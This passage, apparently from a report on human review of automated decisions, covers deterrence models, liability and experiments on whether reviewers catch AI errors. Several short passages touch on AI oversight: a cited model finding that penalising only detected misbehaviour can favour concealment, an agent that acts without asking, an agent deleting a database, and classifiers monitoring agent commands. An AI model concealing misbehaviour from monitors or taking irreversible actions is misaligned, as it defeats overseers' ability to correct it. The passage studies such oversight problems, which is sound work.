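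In the opening example, an error has a 10 percent chance of reaching a reviewer, who then has a 40 percent chance of catching it, so p is 4 percent. A company that gains $20 from each wrongful refusal would be deterred only if it expected a penalty of more than $500 for each one that reviewers catch. Reversal alone falls far short of that, because the company only has to hand back the $20. It keeps the money in the other 96 cases out of 100 and, apart from the paperwork, is never worse off than if it had followed the rules.

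Repeated audits are more likely than a single audit to find a fault that persists. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls (internal safeguards) and notices a deficiency in an inspected control 80 percent of the time. The chance of finding a particular deficient control is 32 percent in one audit (8/20 × 0.8) and 68.6 percent over three annual audits (1 − 0.68³). This increase applies to a faulty matching rule that stays in the software for years, but not to a one-off error if each audit samples only that year's decisions, because only one audit could then find it.

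So far the chance of detection has been a fixed number. In an inspection game, a type of model that researchers have applied to arms control, tax audits and fare evasion, the inspector also makes a choice, and inspecting costs money. If every operator complied, inspectors would find nothing and cut back, some operators would start cheating, and inspections would pay off again. The two sides balance where neither can gain by changing course. In Agarwal and colleagues' version, this happens when

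compliance rate = (reward for a catch − cost of an audit) ÷ (reward for a catch + cost of a false alarm)

audit rate = gain from violating ÷ penalty

The penalty appears only in the second equation. If catching a violation is worth 10 to the inspector, an audit costs 1 and a false alarm adds nothing to that cost, compliance settles at 90 percent. With a gain of 1 from violating the rule and a penalty of 10, inspectors audit 10 percent of cases. Doubling the penalty reduces audits to 5 percent of cases and leaves compliance at 90 percent. Halving the cost of an audit raises compliance to 95 percent.

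The political scientist George Tsebelis (1990) concluded that, under a wide variety of conditions, a more severe penalty has no effect on crime at equilibrium. Not everyone accepts this as a guide to policy. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) treats the result as a paradox and tries to resolve it with a model of how finite populations adapt over time. Agarwal and colleagues add that the equilibrium in their game is generally unstable, so behaviour need not settle there.

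The result also depends on inspectors being free to cut back. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) discusses inspectors who commit to a strategy they announce in advance. A law that makes officials review every suspension, or a fixed tenth of them, is such a commitment, and once the audit rate is fixed, a heavier penalty deters again. But lawmakers can fix the number of reviews more easily than the attention each one gets. Reviewers who rarely find anything can cut back by reading less, and the statistics will still show full coverage.

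### Who pays for an AI system's mistakes

In all these models, whoever breaks the rule also bears the penalty. An AI system has no money or job to lose, so the company or public body that runs it pays any fine. The fine restrains the system only if someone responds by repairing it, retraining it or switching it off. If the welfare office pays the fine but a contractor maintains the matching software, the office may be unable to fix the fault, and the contractor may have no reason to unless their contract passes the fine on to the contractor.

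Developers can also penalise a model during training, which means adjusting it to make some behaviour less likely. A reviewer's ruling does this only if the developer uses it in training. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) argues from a mathematical model that, even then, penalising only the misbehaviour that a monitor detects can favour concealment over honest work.

Legal writers cited by Aghion and Tirole would hold a superior responsible for harm if she could have intervened and her subordinate cannot pay. Software cannot pay, so an AI system always meets the second condition. Aghion and Tirole also report growing support for taking real authority into account, so that directors who oversee fewer activities bear more liability. By the same logic, an official who has 2.16 minutes per case should bear less of the blame for a missed error than the managers who set her workload.

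### Patrols and fire alarms

Reviewers can spend less time looking for errors if the people affected report them. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984), a study of how the US Congress supervises government agencies, contrasts "police patrols" with "fire alarms". In a police patrol, Congress looks for problems itself by reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings. With fire alarms, it gives citizens and interest groups access to information and the right to challenge decisions in court, and deals with the problems they report.

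As Magazinnik's *Introduction to the American Political Process* explains the argument, members of Congress want to be re-elected, so they prefer fire alarms, which direct them to the problems voters care about and leave most of the work of monitoring to others. McCubbins and Schwartz concluded that a Congress that rarely went on patrol was not neglecting its duty.

Reviewers can find errors with less work by checking complaints than by sampling at random. Suppose half of the 200 errors in the earlier example hurt the person concerned and the other half help, for instance by paying too much. If 30 of the 100 people who lost out complain, along with 270 people whose decisions were correct, reviewers have 300 files to read instead of 1,000. With the same catch rate and the same chance of undoing an error, they correct 9 errors instead of 6.

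But complaints reveal none of the overpayments. Cameron and Gordon (2021) make this point in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* with an analysis by the economist Canice Prendergast, in which clients complain when an official denies a benefit but not when the official grants one by mistake. A public body that relied on complaints alone would conclude that its system was too strict, even if it was too generous just as often.

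Cameron and Gordon describe two further weaknesses. If a complainant raises the alarm over every marginal case, the overseer may ignore the serious ones too. In their own analysis of elections, alarms from rival candidates inform voters well only if voters can verify them with almost no effort. Someone who disputes an automated decision often cannot easily prove anything, because the operator holds the data. Colorado's draft rule would help by requiring a notice to state the score and the personal data behind it.

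Operators also adapt to the alarms. Magazinnik cites the political scientist Rachel Potter's objection that agencies respond to their overseers' procedures and can use them to their own advantage. A company that is reviewed only when someone complains could hide the complaint form, or adjust its system so that the errors fall on people who seldom complain. External monitoring can also make officials worry too much about being investigated, as *Selection and Oversight in the Public Sector* argues, using the Los Angeles police as an example. A welfare office with that fear might stop suspending any payments, even those to fraudsters.

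Review that relies on complaints also depends on somebody noticing the harm. If an AI system never shows a job seeker a suitable vacancy, the job seeker will not know to complain, so reviewers have to check for such omissions without waiting for a complaint.

### Paying for harm or preventing it

If nobody can undo the harm, a court can still make the operator pay for it. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, asks when the threat of damages controls risk better than safety rules that apply in advance. A company spends x on care, which lowers the probability of an accident, p(x). If an accident does harm h, the best level of care for society is the one that minimises x + p(x)·h. The company instead minimises

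x + p(x)·q·min(h, y),

where q is the probability that someone sues after an accident and y is the value of the company's assets, since it cannot pay out more than it has.

If an accident causes $1 million of harm, but the company responsible has only $200,000 and victims sue half the time, the company expects to pay $100,000 per accident, a tenth of the harm. A $5,000 precaution that cuts the probability of an accident by one percentage point would prevent $10,000 of expected harm but save the company only $1,000, so the company skips it, and it would spend nothing on care if victims never sued.

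Regulation avoids this problem because the company must meet the standard whether or not anyone would sue. But the regulator in Shavell's model can't tell which companies are riskier, so it sets one standard based on the average risk, which is too strict for safe companies and too lax for dangerous ones. Liability alone is therefore better if victims reliably sue and companies can pay in full. If the threat of a lawsuit is very weak, regulation alone is enough. In between, Shavell recommends using both, with a lower standard than regulation alone would need, because liability pushes the riskier companies to do more than the minimum. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) also considers administrative costs.

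The case for setting rules in advance applies to many automated decisions. If a system wrongly charges 10,000 people $30 each, it does $300,000 of harm, but few people would go to court over $30. Shavell's argument for liability also assumes that companies understand their own risks, and a business that buys an AI system from a vendor may not. In an extension of the model, companies that underestimate the danger take even less care, and a better-informed regulator can compensate for this.

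The regulation in this model is a standard that a company must meet before it starts an activity. This is closer to Ben Green's proposal that an agency should have to justify an AI system before adopting it than to requiring a human signature on every decision. The signature would need its own justification, since it takes staff time in every case.

One advantage of waiting is that people know more after the event. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study activities whose effects on others become clearer only once they have started, but which are costly to undo by then. A competition authority can judge a merger better after the companies have combined, but separating them is then much harder. They find that in some circumstances the regulator should commit to not reopening the matter. An official reviewing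 a suspended payment faces a similar trade-off. After a month, the official may have the employer's corrected payroll records, but the claimant may have lost her home.

Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2022), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, compare prior authorisation, later withdrawal and liability as ways to regulate activities that people learn about by trying them. They favour liability when an activity has only small benefits for others, because it discourages excessive experiments. When those benefits are large, they would rule liability out, because it could deter useful activities. By that reasoning, the threat of damages is better suited to an AI system that mainly saves its operator money than to one that protects thousands of customers from bank fraud.

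How long a review can wait depends on the harm. *Timely inspection and deterrence*, a study of inspections under formal agreements, defines "critical time" as the longest interval within which inspectors must detect a violation for the agreement to achieve its purpose. For the suspended payment, the critical time ends when the rent falls due, and a ruling the next day adds almost nothing to u in the correction formula. If an AI agent deletes the only copy of a database, the critical time is zero. A heavy fine could still deter the operator from letting this happen, because deterrence requires detecting the deletion, not reversing it. But it could do so only if the operator foresaw that the agent might delete the database.

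*The Oversight Game* (2025) models this extreme case. The AI agent can either act or ask, and once it chooses to act, a person cannot override it, so safety depends on the agent choosing to ask. An operator can instead require prior approval for the few actions that nobody can reverse, such as deleting data without a backup, and leave the rest to later review.

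## Experiments on whether reviewers catch AI errors

The correction formula depends on d, the share of errors that reviewers catch among those they see. The worked example used an assumed value of 40 percent. Researchers have measured d by planting errors in what people believe is an AI system's output. Their results range from about 5 percent to more than 80 percent.

Few of these experiments test after-the-fact review. In most, a person gets advice from a system and then makes the decision, or approves an action before the system carries it out. In the closest ones, people check work the system has finished, but the work has not taken effect and no one is waiting for a payment that depends on it.

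### Checking finished work

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, paid 2,784 people in the United States to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each person saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions and had to say whether the value shown next to each table, for one year and one category of emissions, was correct. The researchers had set the values by hand and modelled the wrong ones on mistakes that language models had made in an earlier project. Reviewers had the evidence they needed to contradict the AI, because the full table and the rules for reading it were on the same screen.

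The reviewers caught 82 percent of the typing errors, such as one digit mistaken for another, and about 77 percent of the values taken from the wrong year or category. They caught 31 percent of the errors that only someone who understood the rules could see. By analogy, an official in the welfare office would probably spot a mistyped date of birth but might well confirm a suspension that applied the wrong earnings limit.

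Overall, participants judged about two thirds of the values correctly. That is a modest score, because someone who rejected every value without looking would have got 57 percent. Beck and colleagues counted only the last seven tables, and four of those seven values were wrong.

The time records suggest that careless review would be hard to detect from time stamps. Participants spent an average of 55 seconds both on the tables they judged correctly and on those they got wrong. However, in a statistical model that took account of age, attitudes and other factors, people who spent longer on the whole task did somewhat better.

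The experiment had no group that extracted the values without an AI's suggestion, so it can't show how many mistakes came from automation bias rather than the difficulty of the task. For one table, the AI suggested the right value, but recognising this required knowledge of how companies account for purchased electricity, and only 21 percent of participants accepted it. Reviewers with an accounting background would presumably have done better.

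People also have trouble checking the work of AI agents. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer and records its steps. With the usual long record, participants missed small errors that had large effects on the result. The researchers then built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident in their decisions, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

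*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly failed, and sometimes had a silent defect, meaning that it seemed to work but was wrong. Participants were often highly confident while missing the silent defects, which suggests that a reviewer's confidence is weak evidence that a review worked. Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. In a smaller earlier study, 12 users accepted plausible output without examining it much and noticed the lapse only in retrospect.

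### Following advice

Experiments on advice measure automation bias more directly, because researchers can compare the same person's judgement with good and bad suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review article, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82 percent to 46 percent.

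The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that participants showed little bias when they chose between invented job applicants without AI advice. When they received severely biased recommendations, they followed them about 90 percent of the time.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc reached what looks like the opposite result in three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 people received a prediction of a teacher's performance that other evidence contradicted. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. The two groups were about equally likely to follow it, so the researchers found no automation bias. They also found none in a second experiment with 904 people and a third with 1,345 civil servants.

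The disagreement is mostly about what counts as automation bias. The Dutch experiments tested whether people trust an algorithm more than they would trust an expert giving the same advice. Dratsch and colleagues tested whether a wrong suggestion from a supposed AI makes people less accurate. Both findings can be true if people defer to wrong advice from almost any source that seems competent. Whether the official would have deferred to a colleague just as readily hardly matters to the claimant whose payment the office has suspended.

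In Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's second experiment, participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, again whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. Civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after a national scandal over childcare benefits, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and the researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If reviewers do accept errors more readily for some groups, an office would need to know both the reversal rate and the number of wrong decisions for each group to notice.

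Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested whether adding a person improves accuracy. Their 292 participants, mostly students in Switzerland, predicted how American teenagers had ranked in a national maths test, using nine facts about each teenager and a recommendation from either a statistical model or another person. One group had to submit the recommendation unchanged, while the other could adjust it and did so 63 percent of the time. Predictions were slightly less accurate with adjustments, off by an average of 18.0 percentile points, compared with 17.4 without them.

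Participants also adjusted the worst recommendations slightly less often than the better ones (60 percent against 64 percent), and by smaller amounts. The experiment's design partly explains this, because participants were given the same nine facts that the model used. The model makes its largest errors on teenagers who perform unlike others with similar profiles, and the profiles do not show which teenagers these are. The experiment therefore resembles a review in which the official sees only the payroll record that misled the system. It does not show how well she would do if she could also phone people for more information.

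Having the option to adjust also made people more confident in their predictions (48 out of 100, against 41), although their predictions were slightly worse. It also made them more likely to choose the algorithm over the human adviser (73 percent against 66 percent). These results give some support to Ben Green's worry that human oversight reassures people about tools without making the tools safer, at least among Swiss students with little at stake.

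Doctors in a recent randomised trial had better evidence, since they could listen to recordings of the patient's heart. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI. They told participants that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in validation. Its advice was actually right for 90 percent of the first ten recordings, 60 percent of the next ten, 50 percent of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the on-screen picture of the sound also did not match the audio, which was another sign of a malfunction.

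Participants' accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. By then the AI was always wrong, and since there were only two possible answers, participants agreed with it in the other 42 percent of cases. That rate is too low to call "rubber-stamping". Half of the participants also classified each recording before they saw the AI's advice, and the accuracy of these unaided judgements did not fall over the session, so tiredness is unlikely to explain the decline. From the second block onwards, a doctor who ignored the AI would have done better, but in the first block the AI alone would have been more accurate than the doctors supervising it.

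Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable. When asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said it had. Participants' confidence in their own diagnoses dropped sooner than their trust in the AI, and Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves instead of the AI.

The researchers conclude that hospitals and developers, who can monitor results across many patients, may be better placed than a busy doctor to detect a malfunction. This supports sample audits, since an auditor who knew the right answers to those 40 recordings would have seen the problem by the second block. The trial was artificial, with a steep decline to zero and no patient in the room, and 18 of the 48 participants counted as physicians were final-year medical students.

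### Approval fatigue

People who must approve one action after another may pay less attention as the requests mount up, which is known as approval fatigue. The largest test of this is in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent. In its older default mode, it asks the user for permission before running a command that could change something, so this is a test of prior approval.

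A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to work on coding tasks with the agent. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving the request would not have run anything dangerous. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, blocked it. About 17 percent blocked it when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Testers who click quickly may be more likely to reach 50 requests, which could explain some of the drop.

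Anthropic published these figures to justify a change to its product. In the new default, called auto mode, an automated classifier reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it rates as too risky. The classifier stopped 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own projects at risk. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They might have read the command more carefully if their own files had been at risk, or less carefully if they had been absorbed in real work.

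Testers blocked only six commands that the classifier let through. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, so adding a person to the classifier would have raised the catch rate by barely half a percentage point.

In ordinary use, people approve 97 percent of permission requests in Claude Code. Most commands are harmless, so this doesn't prove that they approve without reading. But 62 percent of users have at some point chosen to skip reviews, either by switching off the permission checks or by telling the agent not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

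The same users reject 39 percent of the plans that the agent presents before it starts a larger piece of work. That figure doesn't measure how often they catch errors, since a user may reject a plan simply because she wants something else. Still, people seem to engage more with a proposal that comes once per task and describes the direction of the work than with a request to run one more command. An operator designing a register of decisions might apply this by letting reviewers read a whole task as one entry, with the individual actions listed underneath, though it is untested whether they would then find more errors.

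These results are evidence against asking for approval of every command, but they don't support later review, because none of the testers reviewed anything afterwards. Someone who reads a log of 200 commands at the end of the day could tire just as quickly, and may also be swayed by knowing how things turned out. A fair comparison would give the same planted errors to two groups, one reviewing before the action and one after it, and measure how much harm each group prevented or reversed.

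### Why people miss rare errors

More than half of the values that counted in the emissions experiment were wrong. Most systems in use make far fewer mistakes, which probably makes the mistakes harder to catch. People who search for something miss it more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage check in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50 percent to 1 percent made searchers four times as likely to miss it.

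Signal detection theory, the usual framework for such tasks, distinguishes two reasons people may miss rare targets: they become worse at telling targets from harmless objects, or they demand more evidence before reporting one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting one rose sharply, while their ability to tell targets from harmless objects did not reliably change. Searchers may also give up sooner, according to another account.

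A numerical example shows why a higher threshold can be reasonable. Suppose that each file leaves an official with an impression of how suspicious it looks, which she could express as a number. The impressions from correct decisions form a bell curve around 0, those from wrong decisions form one around 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. She cancels a decision if the number exceeds her threshold k. Then

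share of errors missed = Φ(k − 2)

share of correct decisions wrongly cancelled = 1 − Φ(k)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The table gives the results for 1,000 decisions.

| Errors among 1,000 decisions | Threshold | Errors missed | Correct decisions cancelled | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 79 | 79 | 159 |
| 500 | 2 | 250 | 11 | 261 |
| 20 | 1 | 3 | 155 | 159 |
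| 20 | 2 | 10 | 22 | 32 |

(Totals are rounded separately.) If half of the decisions are wrong, the official makes fewer mistakes with the lower threshold. If only 20 are wrong, she makes far fewer with the higher one, although she then misses half of the errors. Her eyesight and training are the same in every case. An office that judges its reviewers by overall accuracy is in effect encouraging them to use the higher threshold.

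The correction formula treated d, the catch rate, as independent of the system's error rate, but the low-prevalence effect suggests that d falls as the system improves. If reviewers see every decision, can undo any error and catch 40 percent of a system's 200 mistakes, 120 remain. If the system improves and makes only 100 mistakes, but the catch rate drops to 30 percent, 70 remain. People are still better off with the more accurate system, but reviewers correct 30 mistakes instead of 80.

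It is unclear how far this finding about pictures applies to case files. Caruso and colleagues found a stronger effect when people were told after every item whether they had been right, because they learn from each confirmed "nothing there" that targets are rare. Reviewers of automated decisions seldom get such feedback. In some classification tasks without it, people have even shown the opposite tendency and started to see the rare category in borderline cases. Smaller studies also reported larger effects, which is a common sign of publication bias, and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked the data needed for inclusion.

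Anthropic's result fits the low-prevalence effect, since each tester saw one dangerous command among dozens of safe ones and did worse after a longer run of safe ones. Fatigue would produce the same pattern, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. A break might relieve fatigue, but it would not address the low-prevalence effect, because errors would still be rare.

### Which remedies work

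The evidence on training is mostly indirect and comes from comparing experts with novices. Experience partly protected radiologists in the mammogram study against wrong suggestions. It made no detectable difference in the heart-sound trial, and it didn't reliably reduce the low-prevalence effect in the pooled search studies, where radiologists and airport screeners raised their thresholds much as novices did. Laws that require trained reviewers may therefore help with errors that take knowledge to recognise, such as the misapplied emissions rules, but training alone probably won't keep reviewers alert through hundreds of correct decisions.

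Financial incentives have had mixed results. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95, if they finished among the most accurate tenth. The bonus had no meaningful effect, perhaps because it was small and unlikely to be won, or because people were already doing their best. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when finding them earned a higher reward than finding common ones, although rarity still influenced them more than the reward did. The signal detection example may explain the difference. When errors are rare, a bonus for overall accuracy gives a reviewer no reason to lower her threshold, but a bonus for each error found does. A bonus for each error would also tempt her to cancel correct decisions, so the office would need to penalise wrongful cancellations.

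People's choices also depend on how much work each answer takes. Half of the participants in the emissions experiment had to type in the right value whenever they rejected one. The abstract of *Bias in the Loop* highlights that this led them to accept more wrong values, but the full results show that they also rejected fewer correct ones, and their overall accuracy was 68 percent, against 66 percent without the extra work. An office that mainly wants to find errors should still avoid making it more work to cancel a decision than to confirm it. An official who can confirm a suspension with a click but must write a page to cancel it will lean towards confirming. Colorado's draft rules avoid this by requiring a written justification either way.

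Choosing different reviewers might help more than paying them. Participants who had said in a survey a week earlier that they were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct values. Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age or sex did. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the team that built a system is a poor choice to review its decisions, because it presumably thinks well of the system.

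Many researchers have recommended that people form their own view before they see the AI's, but experiments have given mixed results. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, found that wrong AI support harmed people's judgments more when they saw it before judging a case than when they saw it afterwards. In the heart-sound trial, however, the group that judged first did no better overall. In the last block, when the AI was always wrong, that group was correct 52 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for the group that saw the advice first.

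Participants in that trial could revise their answer after seeing the AI's, and many gave up a correct diagnosis, so the procedure wasted useful independent judgements. An office could instead record the reviewer's first judgement and send any disagreement with the system to a second person. The trial did not test this, and it would be expensive because the reviewer would have to work through each file without knowing the system's decision.

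The most promising way to help reviewers catch rare errors is to make errors appear more often. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a letter T among similar shapes, and one display in ten contained a T. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that always contained a T, and told students afterwards where it was, the students found more of the Ts in the original displays, with no increase in false alarms. Airports already do something similar by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' luggage, mainly to train screeners and monitor their performance.

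The planted cases have to resemble the real ones. When students looked for both a T and an O, planting mostly one letter helped them with that letter much more than with the other. Eye tracking showed that the planted targets drew people's gaze towards similar shapes and did not make them search more thoroughly. A welfare office that plants cases of mistaken identity may therefore get better at finding mistaken identity but no better at finding overlooked disabilities. A good score on a test with planted errors also covers only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant.

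Other attempts have mostly failed. Becker and colleagues list several, including making people wait before they answer, splitting the display in half, and showing searchers which areas they had not looked at. The failure of forced waiting suggests that rules setting a minimum review time may not make reviewers more attentive. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, a team led by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe tried seven remedies, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection. False alarms also rose in that experiment.

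An alternative to test cases is a second reviewer. Some experiments found that using two searchers reduced the low-prevalence effect, but others found no reduction. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image. Test cases are cheaper, however, because adding one planted file to every twenty raises the cost of reading by 5 percent, while adding a second reviewer doubles it.

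## Experiments on judging a decision that has already been made

Someone who reviews a decision after it has taken effect usually knows what the system decided before she reads the evidence. She may also know how the case turned out, and in many offices the decision stands if she does nothing. Psychologists have studied each of these conditions, mostly in experiments with human decisions or AI advice. Reviewing a decision after the fact can distort her judgement, but it can also give her better evidence.

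### Seeing the system's answer first

An official who opens a register entry first reads "payment suspended", and people tend to stay close to the first answer they see, an effect called anchoring. In an experiment in *Bias by Necessity* (2026), people read background information, saw a high or low number either before or after it, and then estimated a quantity. On average, their estimates were 51 percent of the way from that number to the true value when the number came before the information, and 68 percent of the way when it came after.

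*First Impressions* (2026) reports a similar effect for AI summaries shown alongside user reviews. The summaries influenced people's attitudes and purchase intentions more when they came before the reviews, while the reviews had the same influence in either position. A register might therefore bias officials less if each entry put the payroll records and the claimant's account before the system's decision.

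An office could also hide the AI's decision from the official until she has recorded her own view. Agudo and colleagues tested this order with 150 people in Spain, who read witness statements from three criminal cases and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A supposed AI system gave its own rating, which contradicted the statements in one case. Of the people who judged that case before seeing the AI's rating, 66 percent got it right, compared with 37 percent of those who saw the rating first.

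The advantage did not last once the people who had judged first saw the AI's wrong rating and could confirm or change it. Only 43 percent of them then gave the right answer, compared with 34 percent of the group that saw the rating first, a gap small enough to be chance. Only 25 of the 150 people accepted the wrong rating outright, but 67 chose "medium", which was neither the AI's answer nor the right one. Similarly, a welfare official might restore half of a payment that the claimant should get in full.

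A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, gave much the same result. With the AI's wrong ratings on the screen, about 30 percent of each group got all three affected cases right. Two earlier experiments that Agudo and colleagues cite, on pre-trial release and on nutrition, found better results when people judged first, but the doctors in the heart-sound trial gained nothing from it. Agudo and colleagues suggest letting the human decide first, with the AI giving a second opinion and a third party settling disagreements. That would give up the main attraction of after-the-fact review, which is that decisions can take effect when no one is at work.

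Anchoring is a weakness of advance approval as well as later review, because in both cases the reviewer sees the system's answer first. It is harder to avoid in later review, because even if an office removes the system's recommendation from the file, a claimant who calls to ask about a missing payment will reveal it.

### Knowing how the case turned out

People rate the same decision as better or worse depending on how it turned out, which psychologists call outcome bias. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey ran five studies of this with students, reported in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). In one case, a physician decides to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition, knowing that the operation kills 8 percent of patients. Students rated the decision higher if the man survived than if he died, although the physician knew the same things in both versions. Students who were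 asked said that the outcome should not count, but it influenced them anyway.

Hindsight bias is the related tendency to think, once something has happened, that people should have seen it coming. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995) asked one group whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Three quarters thought a flood too unlikely to justify the cost. Another group learned that the city had skipped the precaution and that a flood had followed, and a majority found the city negligent. The researchers tried a procedure meant to counteract the bias, but it made no significant difference.

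People judge machines in a similar way. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), participants did a recognition task with an automated aid. When the aid failed, they lost more trust in it if their own final answer was also wrong. They did not gain extra trust when a correct recommendation led to a good result.

Knowing what happened later is mostly useful for correcting the decision at hand. If the employer has since withdrawn the payroll record, the official should restore the payment, however reasonable the suspension looked on Monday. The bias is harmful when she goes on to judge whether the office or its contractor acted properly.

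Suppose an AI agent deletes old files without backing them up, and 5 percent of these deletions destroy something a customer later needs. The agent is equally careless every time, but a reviewer who objects only when a customer has lost something will approve 95 out of 100 deletions. Even if she examines every entry, the company's chance of being penalised for a deletion is at most 5 percent. If the company saves $20 each time by skipping the backup, only a penalty of more than $400 would deter it.

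Outcome bias can also make an operator too cautious. If a bank's system blocks transfers that are 99 percent likely to be fraudulent, a few of the blocked customers will turn out to be honest. A reviewer who faults the bank each time this happens gives it a reason to let obvious fraud through. Since people find it hard to ignore an outcome they know, an office could have one person judge the system's decision from the information available at the time, and give the later facts only to the official who decides whether to reverse it.

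### Leaving the decision in place

People often stay with an option that is already in place, a tendency called status quo bias. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988), William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser asked people to imagine inheriting money from a great-uncle and choosing among investments such as company shares and government bonds. More people chose an investment when they were told the money was already in it. Similarly, officials may be more willing to leave a suspension in force than they would have been to approve it.

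The effect is probably stronger when the reviewer made the earlier choice herself. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Barry Staw (1976) had business students divide research money between two divisions of a company. After bad results, students who had made the first allocation themselves put more into the failing division than students who had inherited someone else's choice. The pressure of a review can make this worse. *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) describes an experiment by Fox and Staw (1979) in which people put the most money into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board.

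These results support the rule in Colorado's draft that, where feasible, the reviewer should be someone who did not make the original decision. They also suggest that an official who confirmed a suspension should not hear the claimant's appeal.

It is less clear whether an AI decision gains the same advantage from already being in force. The students in Sele and Chugunova's experiment stayed closest to the machine's worst recommendations, but those recommendations had not taken effect. Anchoring or a lack of better evidence could explain the result just as well.

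### Time limits

Moving away from a first answer takes effort, and people in a hurry stop early. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) tested whether more time would help, in two online studies of people making decisions with AI advice. In the first, giving people more time reduced how much the AI's answer influenced them. The second tested dividing limited time so that cases in which the AI was less confident got more of it. A welfare office could do the same by giving uncertain matches ten minutes and clear ones two, although this fails when the system is confident and wrong.

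AI suggestions also influence experts. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. They gave their own first judgement slightly more weight than the AI's. But they moved towards the AI's estimate whether or not it would improve their answer, and they moved further under time stress.

Asking people to judge first also takes time. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) compared showing AI advice from the start with showing it only after people had given an answer. Under time pressure, people worked significantly faster when they saw the advice from the start, and in some conditions they were no less accurate. People who answered first relied on wrong advice marginally more with time pressure than without.

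All three experiments limited the time for a single case, whereas under a ratification deadline officials have to divide their time among many cases.

### What waiting can add

A later reviewer may have more facts and less reason to rush, but she can undo fewer errors. The correction formula, C = r × d × u, shows how long to wait before reviewing. The figures below are assumptions, including that officials review every decision (r = 1).

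| When the official rules | Errors caught (d) | Caught errors still reversible (u) | Errors corrected (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 40% | 100% | 40% |
| After two days | 70% | 90% | 63% |
| After a month | 80% | 30% | 24% |

In this example, waiting two days corrects more errors than ruling at once, but waiting a month corrects fewer. The best time to rule depends on whether evidence arrives faster than the harm becomes permanent. Prior approval can use the same evidence only if the decision is delayed too, and a fraudster would keep receiving money in the meantime.

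Waiting helps only if somebody collects evidence in the meantime. If an entry sits unopened for two days, the official learns nothing new, and by then a witness may have forgotten details or a shop may have recorded over its security footage.

### People who expect to be checked

Review is also meant to restrain the people who run a system, and expecting it may affect them before any review begins. Tetlock and colleagues asked 325 people for their views on four political issues, including the death penalty. Some expected to justify their opinions to another participant whose views they didn't know, and others believed their answers were anonymous. Some wrote down their thoughts before committing to an opinion, and others did so afterwards.

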